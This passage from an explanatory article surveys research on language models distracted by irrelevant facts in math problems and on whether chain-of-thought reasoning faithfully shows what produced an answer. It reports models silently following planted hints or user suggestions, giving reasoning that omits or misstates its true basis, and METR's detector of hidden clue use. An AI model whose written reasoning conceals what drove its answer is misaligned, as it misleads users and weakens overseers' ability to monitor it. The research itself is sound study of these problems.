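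| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested without | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 44 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 96 |
| More | 65.8 | 69.4 | 95 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 95 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 78.1 | 94 |

Training with distractors nearly eliminated their effect, however many were used. Training with many distractors did not reduce accuracy on problems without them, unlike the exemplars in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. Training with a small or moderate number reduced that accuracy by more than 12 points, for reasons that are unclear.

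These are the best results of any remedy, but they come from the easiest test. The same program generated the training and test problems, so the test used kinds of distractors and sentences that the model had already seen. Yang and colleagues also tested problems that differed from the training problems only in length, with 16 to 22 steps instead of at most 15. On these, the model trained with many distractors scored 18.6%, the one trained with none scored 13.2%, and the one trained with few scored 6.9%. No one has shown that a model trained on these generated problems would ignore other kinds of distractors, such as a neighbor's shampoo in a problem about soap.

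The researchers then added a search. At each step, the trained model proposes several next steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution. The search extends only the best ones and keeps the final solution with the highest score. The researchers had trained the scoring model on solutions to which they had added irrelevant quantities and arithmetic errors.

On the longer problems, the search raised the best model from 18.6% to 24.2%. On problems of familiar length it added only 1.5 points, and for the model trained without distractors it added half a point, from 35.9% to 36.4%. A search can select only from the steps that the model generates, so it couldn't make up for the lack of training with distractors. Generating and scoring several candidates at every step also takes more computation.

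### Rewarding a model for finding what it needs

*Lost in the Noise* trained three open reasoning models on questions with answers, some accompanied by useful hints, some by distractors and some by both. Learning directly from the example answers lowered the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type. The paper attributes the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. This may be why the result differs so much from that of GSM-DC, which tested only the skill that the model had just practiced.

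Reinforcement learning did better. One version rewarded only correct final answers, so a model earned the same reward whether it ignored the distractors, got lucky or already knew the answer. A second version also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge model compared with the hint. The table shows harmonic means over the benchmark's eleven datasets.

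| Remedy | Qwen3-4B, random documents | Qwen3-4B, task-like text | Qwen3-30B, random documents | Qwen3-30B, task-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.6 | 45.5 | 41.6 |
| Training on example answers | 21.2 | 16.7 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 38.1 | 31.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 |
| Reward for answer and source | 44.6 | 33.4 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

The paper reports 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents and both rewards, but the harmonic mean of the eleven underlying scores is 44.6. That mean depends heavily on one reasoning dataset, where the model scored 33.4 with both rewards and 15.9 with the answer reward alone. If the 33.4 were replaced with 15.9, the mean would be 39.4, barely above the mean with the answer reward alone. For the larger model, the extra reward added 1 to 2 points.

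Results on the separate datasets suggest that rewarding the source helps when there is a useful passage to find. On the three datasets that ask about retrieved documents, this reward added 4 to 5 points for Qwen3-4B when the distractors were random documents. It made no consistent difference on AIME problems, which have no useful passage. With random documents, Qwen3-4B's AIME score rose from 18.7% to 27.7% with the answer reward alone and to 28.8% with both rewards. With task-like text, it rose from 14.4% to 27.2% with the answer reward alone, but only to 25.5% with both. The larger model's AIME scores fell slightly after training in both of those conditions, whichever reward it received.

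## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

The repairs above make wrong answers rarer, but users still have to decide whether to trust a particular answer, often with only the written reasoning to judge it by. That reasoning can be a good argument for the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

A model that had memorized the answer to the apple problem, or taken it from a user's suggestion, could still write a valid chain for it. Conversely, a model might write, "Liz has 4 peaches, so together they have 5 + 7 + 4 = 16." This is a bad argument, because Liz isn't part of the question, but it may accurately describe how the model got 16.

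Anyone who has the problem can check whether the written reasoning is sound. To test whether it shows what produced the answer, researchers have to change the prompt or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

### Hints that chains leave out

Most of the evidence that chains of thought mislead comes from experiments that plant hints in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing cue, such as a set of examples in which the correct choice was always (A). According to the blogger nostalgebraist's summary in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the cue affected the final answers, but none of the chains mentioned it.

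Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, repeated two of these tests on a long-outdated model closely related to Claude 1.3. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell by 21.3 points, and the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. Examples in the prompt whose answer was always (A) lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the effect depended heavily on the cue.

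Chen and colleagues (2025) used hints to test reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In these tests, the model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain should mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models without special reasoning training. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain didn't mention the hint.

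Newer reasoning models mention hints much more often, at least in their chains. These models write a long chain of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The chain acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. In 55.4% of cases only the chain acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the chain nor the answer did.

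The two studies used different models, hints and judges, so the drop from 80% to 12% isn't a reliable measure of progress. But it does show that no single omission rate applies to all chains of thought.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

People rarely plant hints in their own questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. A model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

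Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. The printed chain gave the reason that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. By that reasoning, the answer to the second question should be yes, but the model answered no 126 times out of 200. One of those chains gave the reason that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense. Neither chain looks suspicious alone, but the two together suggest that something other than the stated geography favored "no".

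Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 points and its errors fit its general tendency to favor yes or no on similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met this standard for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models date from 2024 or early 2025.

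The lowest unfaithfulness rates may not mean much. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which is higher than several models' unfaithfulness rates.

The reversed wording may also lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. The chain would then accurately report what the model recalled, even though the recall was wrong. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument, so recall could explain many of them. Another 18% had the same facts but different arguments, which recall can't explain.

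Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers with missing arguments. One competition problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found an example for n = 1 and tried a single combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any larger n, although its written reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers asked the same model to judge this step in a separate conversation, it labeled the step invalid.

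A careful reader could catch that gap without knowing anything about the model. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore conclude that chains of thought are more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for confirming that it is right.

### When the answer has to pass through the chain

A hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" takes no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research organization METR tested hints that were puzzles.

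The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. They then added clues to the problems. In one, an email contains a riddle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply says the target answer is 4 more than the riddle's solution. A model that answers 15 has almost certainly used the clue, since it couldn't solve the original problem.

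METR estimated how much probability the model gave to each clue's solution when it had to answer without writing any steps. If that probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as needing written steps. Among 21,272 solutions that used such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue. The three simple hints that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model it tried.

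Written reasoning can omit a consideration that the model can use without writing it down, but it is much less likely to omit a calculation that the model can't do without writing it down. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of evidence.

School problems are fairly easy, and many current models can probably add 4 to 12 without writing the sum. A model could therefore include Liz's peaches in the total without showing it. If the calculation with the peaches were harder, the model would be more likely to write it out.

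A trace judged faithful may also omit what a reader needs to know. METR counted a trace as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. One of METR's invented examples passes even though the trace attributes the numbers to a dream. The solution that subtracted 10 from Lucy's bank balance would also pass because it shows the subtraction, even though it never says that the 10 is her mother's rent. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

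METR also built a detector, a language model that was given the problem and the chain but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for clues that needed no written steps, it caught about 99%. However, the detector was distinguishing real solutions to hard problems from solutions that took the answer from elsewhere. Those differ much more than a school-problem sum that includes the peaches differs from one that leaves them out.

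The models METR tested, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, often ignored clues unless METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues in their reasoning. METR tried other prompts designed to make the models leave more out of their reasoning, and reports that its results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

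### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to researchers treating chains of thought as explanations. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought in building a model or dataset also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that the evidence from hints supports only the narrower claim that a chain may be incomplete without being false. A short text can't list everything that affected a model's answer, and a chain that leaves out the hint may still be accurate about other considerations. They tested this idea in several ways.

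In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had influenced it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains that didn't mention the hint, and in one setting for as many as 60%. In another test, they sampled many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model, this chance came close to 90% with 16 chains when the hint was a professor's opinion. It stayed low for the other two small models, and hardly rose for any of the three when the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares marking an option.

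The 90% figure is weaker support than it appears. If each chain independently mentioned the hint just 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 89\%.$$

The figure can therefore be high for 16 chains even if it is low for the single chain that a user reads. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the concern that the measure picks out favorable chains. They respond that luck should have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, but a difference in how often each kind is mentioned would also explain the uneven growth.

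Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and c the chain that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the chain written for that version, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

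$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[p(x', c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \text{through the chain} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c') - p(x, c)].$$

The second effect measures how the model's answer changes when it sees the plain question along with the chain it wrote under the hint's influence. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. These chains therefore influenced the answer and were not merely added after the model had settled on one.

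That is good evidence that chains have something to do with answers, but it is less reassuring for a reader who wants to find a distractor. A chain can carry the effect of a hint without mentioning it, just as the solution to the soap problem used the neighbor's 10 months as if they were Maria's. Whether the chain is incomplete or unfaithful, the reader can't tell from it why that number is there.

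nostalgebraist makes a more practical point, as Arcuschin and colleagues summarize it: other methods of explaining a model's behavior have similar problems with faithfulness and provide less expressive explanations. This is a reason to keep reading chains, but it doesn't make any particular chain more reliable.

### Changing the chain itself

If a model relies on its chain of thought, a change to the chain should change the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on an older 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They cut chains short, reworded them, replaced them with dots and inserted mistakes into them.

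The chain clearly determined the model's answer to one question, in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model went on to calculate 6%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

Removing some or all of the written reasoning changed fewer than 10% of a model's answers on three sets of science questions, but removing enough of it changed over 60% on algebra word problems. Without written reasoning, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out reasoning also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Both patterns suggest that models depend less on written reasoning when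 they can answer without it. If so, current models' high scores on school mathematics are a reason to expect that they depend less on it there.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. One version of the beginning contained an arithmetic error, and another contained unnecessary remarks. Each test used 100 problems. The table shows accuracy in percent with the original and altered beginnings.

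| Model | Before error | With error | Before extra steps | With extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

Arithmetic errors lowered the two smallest models' scores by 56 and 58 points, while extra steps lowered no model's score by more than 6. The smaller drop doesn't show that models can easily ignore distractors, because the extra steps appeared in a solution that already used the right quantities. In one printed example, about the ages of Rachel and Leah, the supplied text includes the final answer, so the model only had to repeat it.

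The models responded to the errors in different ways. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more. The altered solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 to get 27. In another, the altered solution calculated 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also used 33, but did not identify the wrong figure.

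A false remark could also lead to a wrong answer without being used in the calculation. In a problem about adding 5 squats a day, the altered solution correctly reached 45 but then included a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60, without using the 4. This error resembles the wrong minus sign in the program for Jessica's age.

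Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied ready-made solutions, but in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered chains of thought that nine open-weight reasoning models had written themselves. They used only problems that every model had solved, interrupted each chain at one of five points, and let the model continue from there eight times. The changes included false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia.

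In most cases the models recovered in more than half of the eight attempts, though the smallest model did worst. After a passage about slavery and the Constitution, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on," stated that its problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to it. Recovery often took extra reasoning, and inserting Wikipedia text made the rest of the chain 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model.

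Rewording the chain reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it was meant to preserve the meaning. It also lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to about 8%. Doubt seems to help models recover, since adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in the chain raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 points. The missing doubt may not fully explain the loss of accuracy, though, because the rewording changed everything written so far, while the other interventions changed only one step.

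Recovery improves accuracy because one bad step no longer ruins the answer, but it also makes the chain a less reliable record of what produced that answer. If a model reaches the same answer whether a step contains 33 or 89, that step didn't determine the answer, and a reader can't use it to explain the result. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier experiments with the same implication, in which the conclusion often stayed the same after researchers disrupted the chain's logic.

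How much this matters depends on whether the written reasoning shows the correction. Gemini wrote that the $89 was a typo, so its chain showed both the error and the correction. Mistral's correction was harder to trace. If a model continued with the right figure without mentioning the error, its chain would contain a false step followed by a correct answer that doesn't depend on it.

If editing the chain does change the answer, that doesn't guarantee the chain is faithful either. If someone changed the 10 in Lucy's solution to 20, the model would probably answer 56 instead of 66. That would show that the written number affects the answer, but not where the number came from.

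### Answering subquestions separately

Least-to-most prompting keeps the full problem in the prompt while the model answers each part, which is how the rent got back into Lucy's balance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a stricter method called factored decomposition. The model splits a question into subquestions, answers each in a new prompt that doesn't contain the original question, and then combines the answers.

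For example, the question might be whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. One prompt asks when The Shins formed (1996) and another asks when Paramore formed (2004). If the user had suggested an answer to the original question, neither prompt would contain the suggestion.

The researchers compared this with ordinary chains and with a method close to least-to-most prompting, in which the model answers subquestions one after another in a single prompt. They used 1,200 questions from four sets, none of which covered school mathematics. Accuracy lost is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

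| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one prompt | Subquestions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering subquestions in separate prompts was 4.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought, and only 2.1 points more accurate than using exemplars without any reasoning. Some of the drop from chain-of-thought came from subquestions that made no sense without the original context. But the final answer depended more on the written steps, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy less than half as much as it did with chain-of-thought.

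Using subquestions in a single prompt made the answer depend more on the written steps than an ordinary chain did, but it also made a wrong suggestion more harmful. Writing subquestions wasn't enough to stop the suggestion from affecting the answer. Removing it from the model's view seems to be what helped.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat the smaller loss from suggestions as a sign of greater faithfulness, because the reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. Strictly, the smaller loss shows only that suggestions influenced fewer answers. When a suggestion did influence an answer, the reasoning was no more likely to mention it. Reduced influence is still useful in itself to someone worried about distractors.

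The method might help with Lucy's problem, since a model given only 65 + 15 − 4 couldn't include the rent in its calculation. But the model that writes the subquestions is given the whole problem and might write one about the rent. It is also given the original question again when it combines the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't test distractors, and their model dates from 2023, so it is unclear how much the method would protect a current model.

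### From hints to distractors

There are good reasons to expect written reasoning to omit influential hints and influential irrelevant facts at different rates. If chains fail to mention 12% of influential hints, they may omit a different share of influential distractors. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a distinction between faithfulness under planted hints and faithfulness in general.

When a model uses a distractor in its calculation, that may be easier to see in the written reasoning than its use of a hint. A hint names an answer, so the model can adopt that answer and write an argument for it without using the hint. Because "Liz has 4 peaches" doesn't name an answer, the model has to add the 4 to something to get to 16. If it writes out its sums, the 4 will usually appear.

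A hint's influence is also easier to establish than a distractor's. When a model switches from its own answer to the one the hint recommends, the hint is fairly clearly the cause. A distractor can lead to several wrong answers, as it did in the soap problem, and a model sometimes changes its answer for unrelated reasons.

Many hint studies treat an acknowledgment of the hint as a sign of faithfulness, but a mention of an irrelevant fact is ambiguous. A chain may include Liz's peaches in the total, or it may mention them only to show why they don't count. To identify silent use, a researcher would have to check whether the chain describes the fact as relevant and whether the fact changed the answer.

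Some effects of distractors don't closely resemble anything in these tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint studies usually plant one known cue and measure one behavior chosen in advance. It also describes chains that state no false cause but still don't let a reader predict what the model will do. A distractor that makes a model choose the wrong operation, as in the program for Jessica's age, could produce such a chain.

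## Testing whether an answer depends on an irrelevant quantity

In the fairground problem from Shi and colleagues, Jeanne has 5 tickets and the three rides cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 13 − 5 = 8 more. The problem also includes the irrelevant fact that her neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. Because the two numbers are the same, a reply of "8" would count as correct on a benchmark whether the model did the subtraction or copied the neighbor's distance.

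### Listing every number

The easiest check requires no further model runs. The reader lists each number in the problem, what it measures, and whether and why the solution needs it, then checks whether the model's step-by-step reasoning uses any number the solution doesn't need.

| Number | What it measures | Why the solution needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Price of the Ferris wheel | Part of the total cost |
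| 4 | Price of the roller coaster | Part of the total cost |
| 4 | Price of the bumper cars | Part of the total cost |
| 5 | Tickets Jeanne has | Reduces what she must buy |
| 8 | Kilometers the neighbor rides | No reason |

A list like this would have shown that the 10 in Lucy's bank balance could only be her mother's rent, and that the 10 months in the soap problem referred to the neighbor's shampoo. The last column matters because a chain of reasoning can skip numbers and still be valid. For example, "4 + 4 = 8" correctly solves the fairground problem because Jeanne's 5 tickets cover the Ferris wheel.

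The list won't reveal a wrong operation, such as the minus sign in the program for Jessica's age, unless the reader also checks each calculation. It also can't show where the answer came from, because a model could take 8 from the neighbor and then write 13 − 5 = 8 to match. A mention of the neighbor doesn't prove that the model used the irrelevant number, but it is a good reason to look closer, since Sun and colleagues found that such mentions were more common in wrong answers.

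### Programs that look for unneeded steps

Nobody can make such lists for thousands of solutions, so an automatic check would be useful. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) tested whether programs that grade reasoning detect steps that are true but contribute nothing. Lee and Yu added one of five kinds of padding to each of 7,473 GSM8K solutions: an exact repeat, a paraphrase, a breakdown into tiny steps, a circular check or an irrelevant remark. In a solution where the adults at a game pay $80, one irrelevant remark was that they had chosen to spend their money on tickets rather than concessions. The table shows the percentage of steps that each grader kept.

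| Grader | Irrelevant remarks | Original steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-34B | 3.3 | 91.2 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 15.1 | 95.7 |
| CAID | 16.0 | 51.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 84.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97.5 | 95.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and ThinkPRM-14B mainly score correctness, and they kept most of the irrelevant remarks. ReasonEval also scores redundancy. Its larger version removed nearly all the irrelevant remarks but kept 78% of the exact repeats.

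CAID, Lee and Yu's own measure, estimates how much new information each step adds by comparing it with the previous step and the problem. It left only about half of the original steps unchanged, but marked almost all the others for shortening rather than deletion. To test those judgments, Lee and Yu shortened chains that Llama 3.1 8B had written for GSM8K, removed the final answers and had the model work them out again. The chains became 31% shorter, and accuracy went from 82.0% to 81.1%. When they deleted half the steps at random instead, accuracy fell to 66.7%.

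These results only partly apply to distractors. The researchers added the remarks to finished solutions, so none of the remarks had caused an error in the reasoning. CAID also judges a step's relevance by how closely it resembles the problem, so a step about the neighbor's ride could count as relevant if the problem mentions that ride.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) looks for the earliest step in a solution from which a judge model can recover the answer. The judge needed only the first of 86 steps in one DeepSeek-R1 solution, but all 45 steps in another. The steps the judge needed may not be the same ones that influenced R1's answer.

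### Deleting the sentence and changing its number

Rerunning the problem tests the model's behavior directly. The reader runs it once without the sentence about the neighbor, then again with the sentence restored but a different number in it, such as 37. Calculations with the ticket prices should be unlikely to produce the new number. It should also be similar in size to the other numbers, because numbers of very different size did slightly less harm in GSM-IC. The table shows answers from four imaginary models.

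| What the model does | Original | Sentence deleted | 8 changed to 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the tickets | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copies the neighbor's number | 8 | Unpredictable | 37 |
| Adds the neighbor's number to the right answer | 16 | 8 | 45 |
| Forgets a 4-ticket ride whenever the sentence is there | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the fairground case, deleting the irrelevant sentence can't establish whether the model copied the 8 from it, because a model that had copied might do the subtraction once the sentence was gone and get 8 again. Changing the number to 37 can establish this, because only a model that copies would answer 37. However, changing the number misses the disturbance in the last row, which deletion reveals.

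A model that always answered 8, whatever the problem, would pass both tests, so it helps to change a relevant fact as well. If Jeanne has 6 tickets, the correct answer becomes 7, but a model that copies the neighbor's number will still give 8.

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022) used some changes that altered the correct result and others that left it the same. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports results for now-obsolete models. Small versions of GPT-2 barely responded to either kind of change, so their stability when the correct result stayed the same was not evidence of understanding. For text-davinci-003, the effect of changing the wording as a whole differed by 76% from the effect of changing only the irrelevant parts.

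### Repeating each version

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that comparing one answer from each version isn't enough. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if the edit had no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, does not fully remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects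 the order in which it adds numbers and so how it rounds them. After the researchers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A changed answer to the fairground problem might come from sensitivity to any edit, so it helps to try a harmless edit elsewhere for comparison. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026), three models wrote programs at temperature zero, three times for each prompt. Programs written from the same prompt got different test results in only 2 of 324 cases, but tiny edits to the prompt could change the result. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder left out a security check.

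Single answers vary more at higher temperatures. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) drew three answers per case from four models on clinical cases about genetic resistance to drugs. The overall rate at which models endorsed the drug in resistant cases changed by at most 4.8 points between repeats, but all three answers agreed in only 75.6% to 88.8% of cases. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model would give the same answer to a case again.

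Suppose a model answers the fairground problem correctly in all ten runs without the sentence about the neighbor and in six of ten with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With five correct answers instead of six, the figure is 3%. Smaller effects need many more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% requires roughly 130 runs of each version.

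Finding no difference is also weak evidence that none exists. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question and told it to play various roles. Their test detected a change in its answers when it played a comedian, but not when it played a child.

Repeating only the original problem, as self-consistency does, would not help if the model made the same mistake every time.

### When the reader doesn't know which fact is irrelevant

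A reader who doesn't know which fact to suspect can delete one fact at a time and rerun the problem. Deleting a needed fact should change the answer or lead the model to say that it can't answer. If a model still gives 8 after the reader deletes Jeanne's 5 tickets, the 8 may have come from the fact about the neighbor.

Testing many facts makes false alarms more likely. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 1% for each. This stricter threshold requires more runs.

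Deleting sentences one by one takes too long for a large document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and measure how probable the original response still is. After repeating this, usually 32 times, they fit a simple model,

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where p is the probability of the original response, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. That is why 32 deletions were enough for one text of 98 sentences. On Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, the weights predicted the effect of removing sentences better than the models' attention did.

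Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a model to make a statement from sentences that support the statement. The sentence about the neighbor's ride could cause a model to answer 8, even though it cannot support that answer. Their method finds only causes, so the sentences about Jeanne's tickets and the neighbor's ride might both receive large weights, and the reader would still have to decide which one belongs in the solution.

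The method can also miss a cause. If a problem stated Jeanne's number of tickets twice, deleting only one of the statements might change nothing. A statement that follows from an earlier part of the response, as "He is 34 years old" follows from "He was born in 1990," may also appear to have no source. The last line of a chain often follows from earlier lines in this way. For short word problems, deleting one fact at a time works better than deleting half of them, because deleting half would usually leave nothing to solve.

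### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation mentions

Once a reader has measured each fact's influence, the next step is to check whether the explanation gives the influential facts as reasons. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. GPT-4o identified the facts in each question and rewrote the question with one fact removed or, in some tests, replaced. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version. They measured a fact's effect by how far the distribution of answers moved, using a standard distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

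$$\text{effect}_j = \text{average over edits } x' \text{ of fact } j \text{ of } D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x')\,\|\,P(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here x is the original question and y is the answer. They also measured how often the explanations implied that each fact had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the facts in a question. A score of 1 means the two measures rise and fall together perfectly.

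| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the uncertainty is large. GPT-4o's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. GPT-4o also made some mistakes when editing the questions. The method can also fail when facts are closely related.

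In one medical question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

In another case, as in the fairground problem, an acceptable answer depended on a fact that the explanation left out. The question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. His actions were still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the cautious answer. Matton and colleagues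 suggest that safety training was responsible.

Simpler scores can be misleading. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts a failure only when an edit changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention what was edited. If edits changed 5% of answers and the explanations never mentioned them, the score would still be 95%. The percentage of changed answers whose explanations mention the edit is more informative.

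*RFEval* (2026) changes the model's reasoning instead of the problem, so it can't show whether the neighbor's 8 kilometers affected the answer.

### How much a fluent chain is worth

A fluent chain is some evidence that an answer is right, but wrong answers often come with fluent chains too. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 72% of answers are right, about the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting on GSM-IC in 2023. The other rates here are invented. If a fluent chain accompanies 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, then

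$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{0.72 \times 0.95}{0.72 \times 0.95 + 0.28 \times 0.60} \approx 80\%.$$

Now suppose the reader checks the relevance of every number, and that 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.72 \times 0.95}{0.72 \times 0.95 + 0.28 \times 0.20} \approx 92\%.$$

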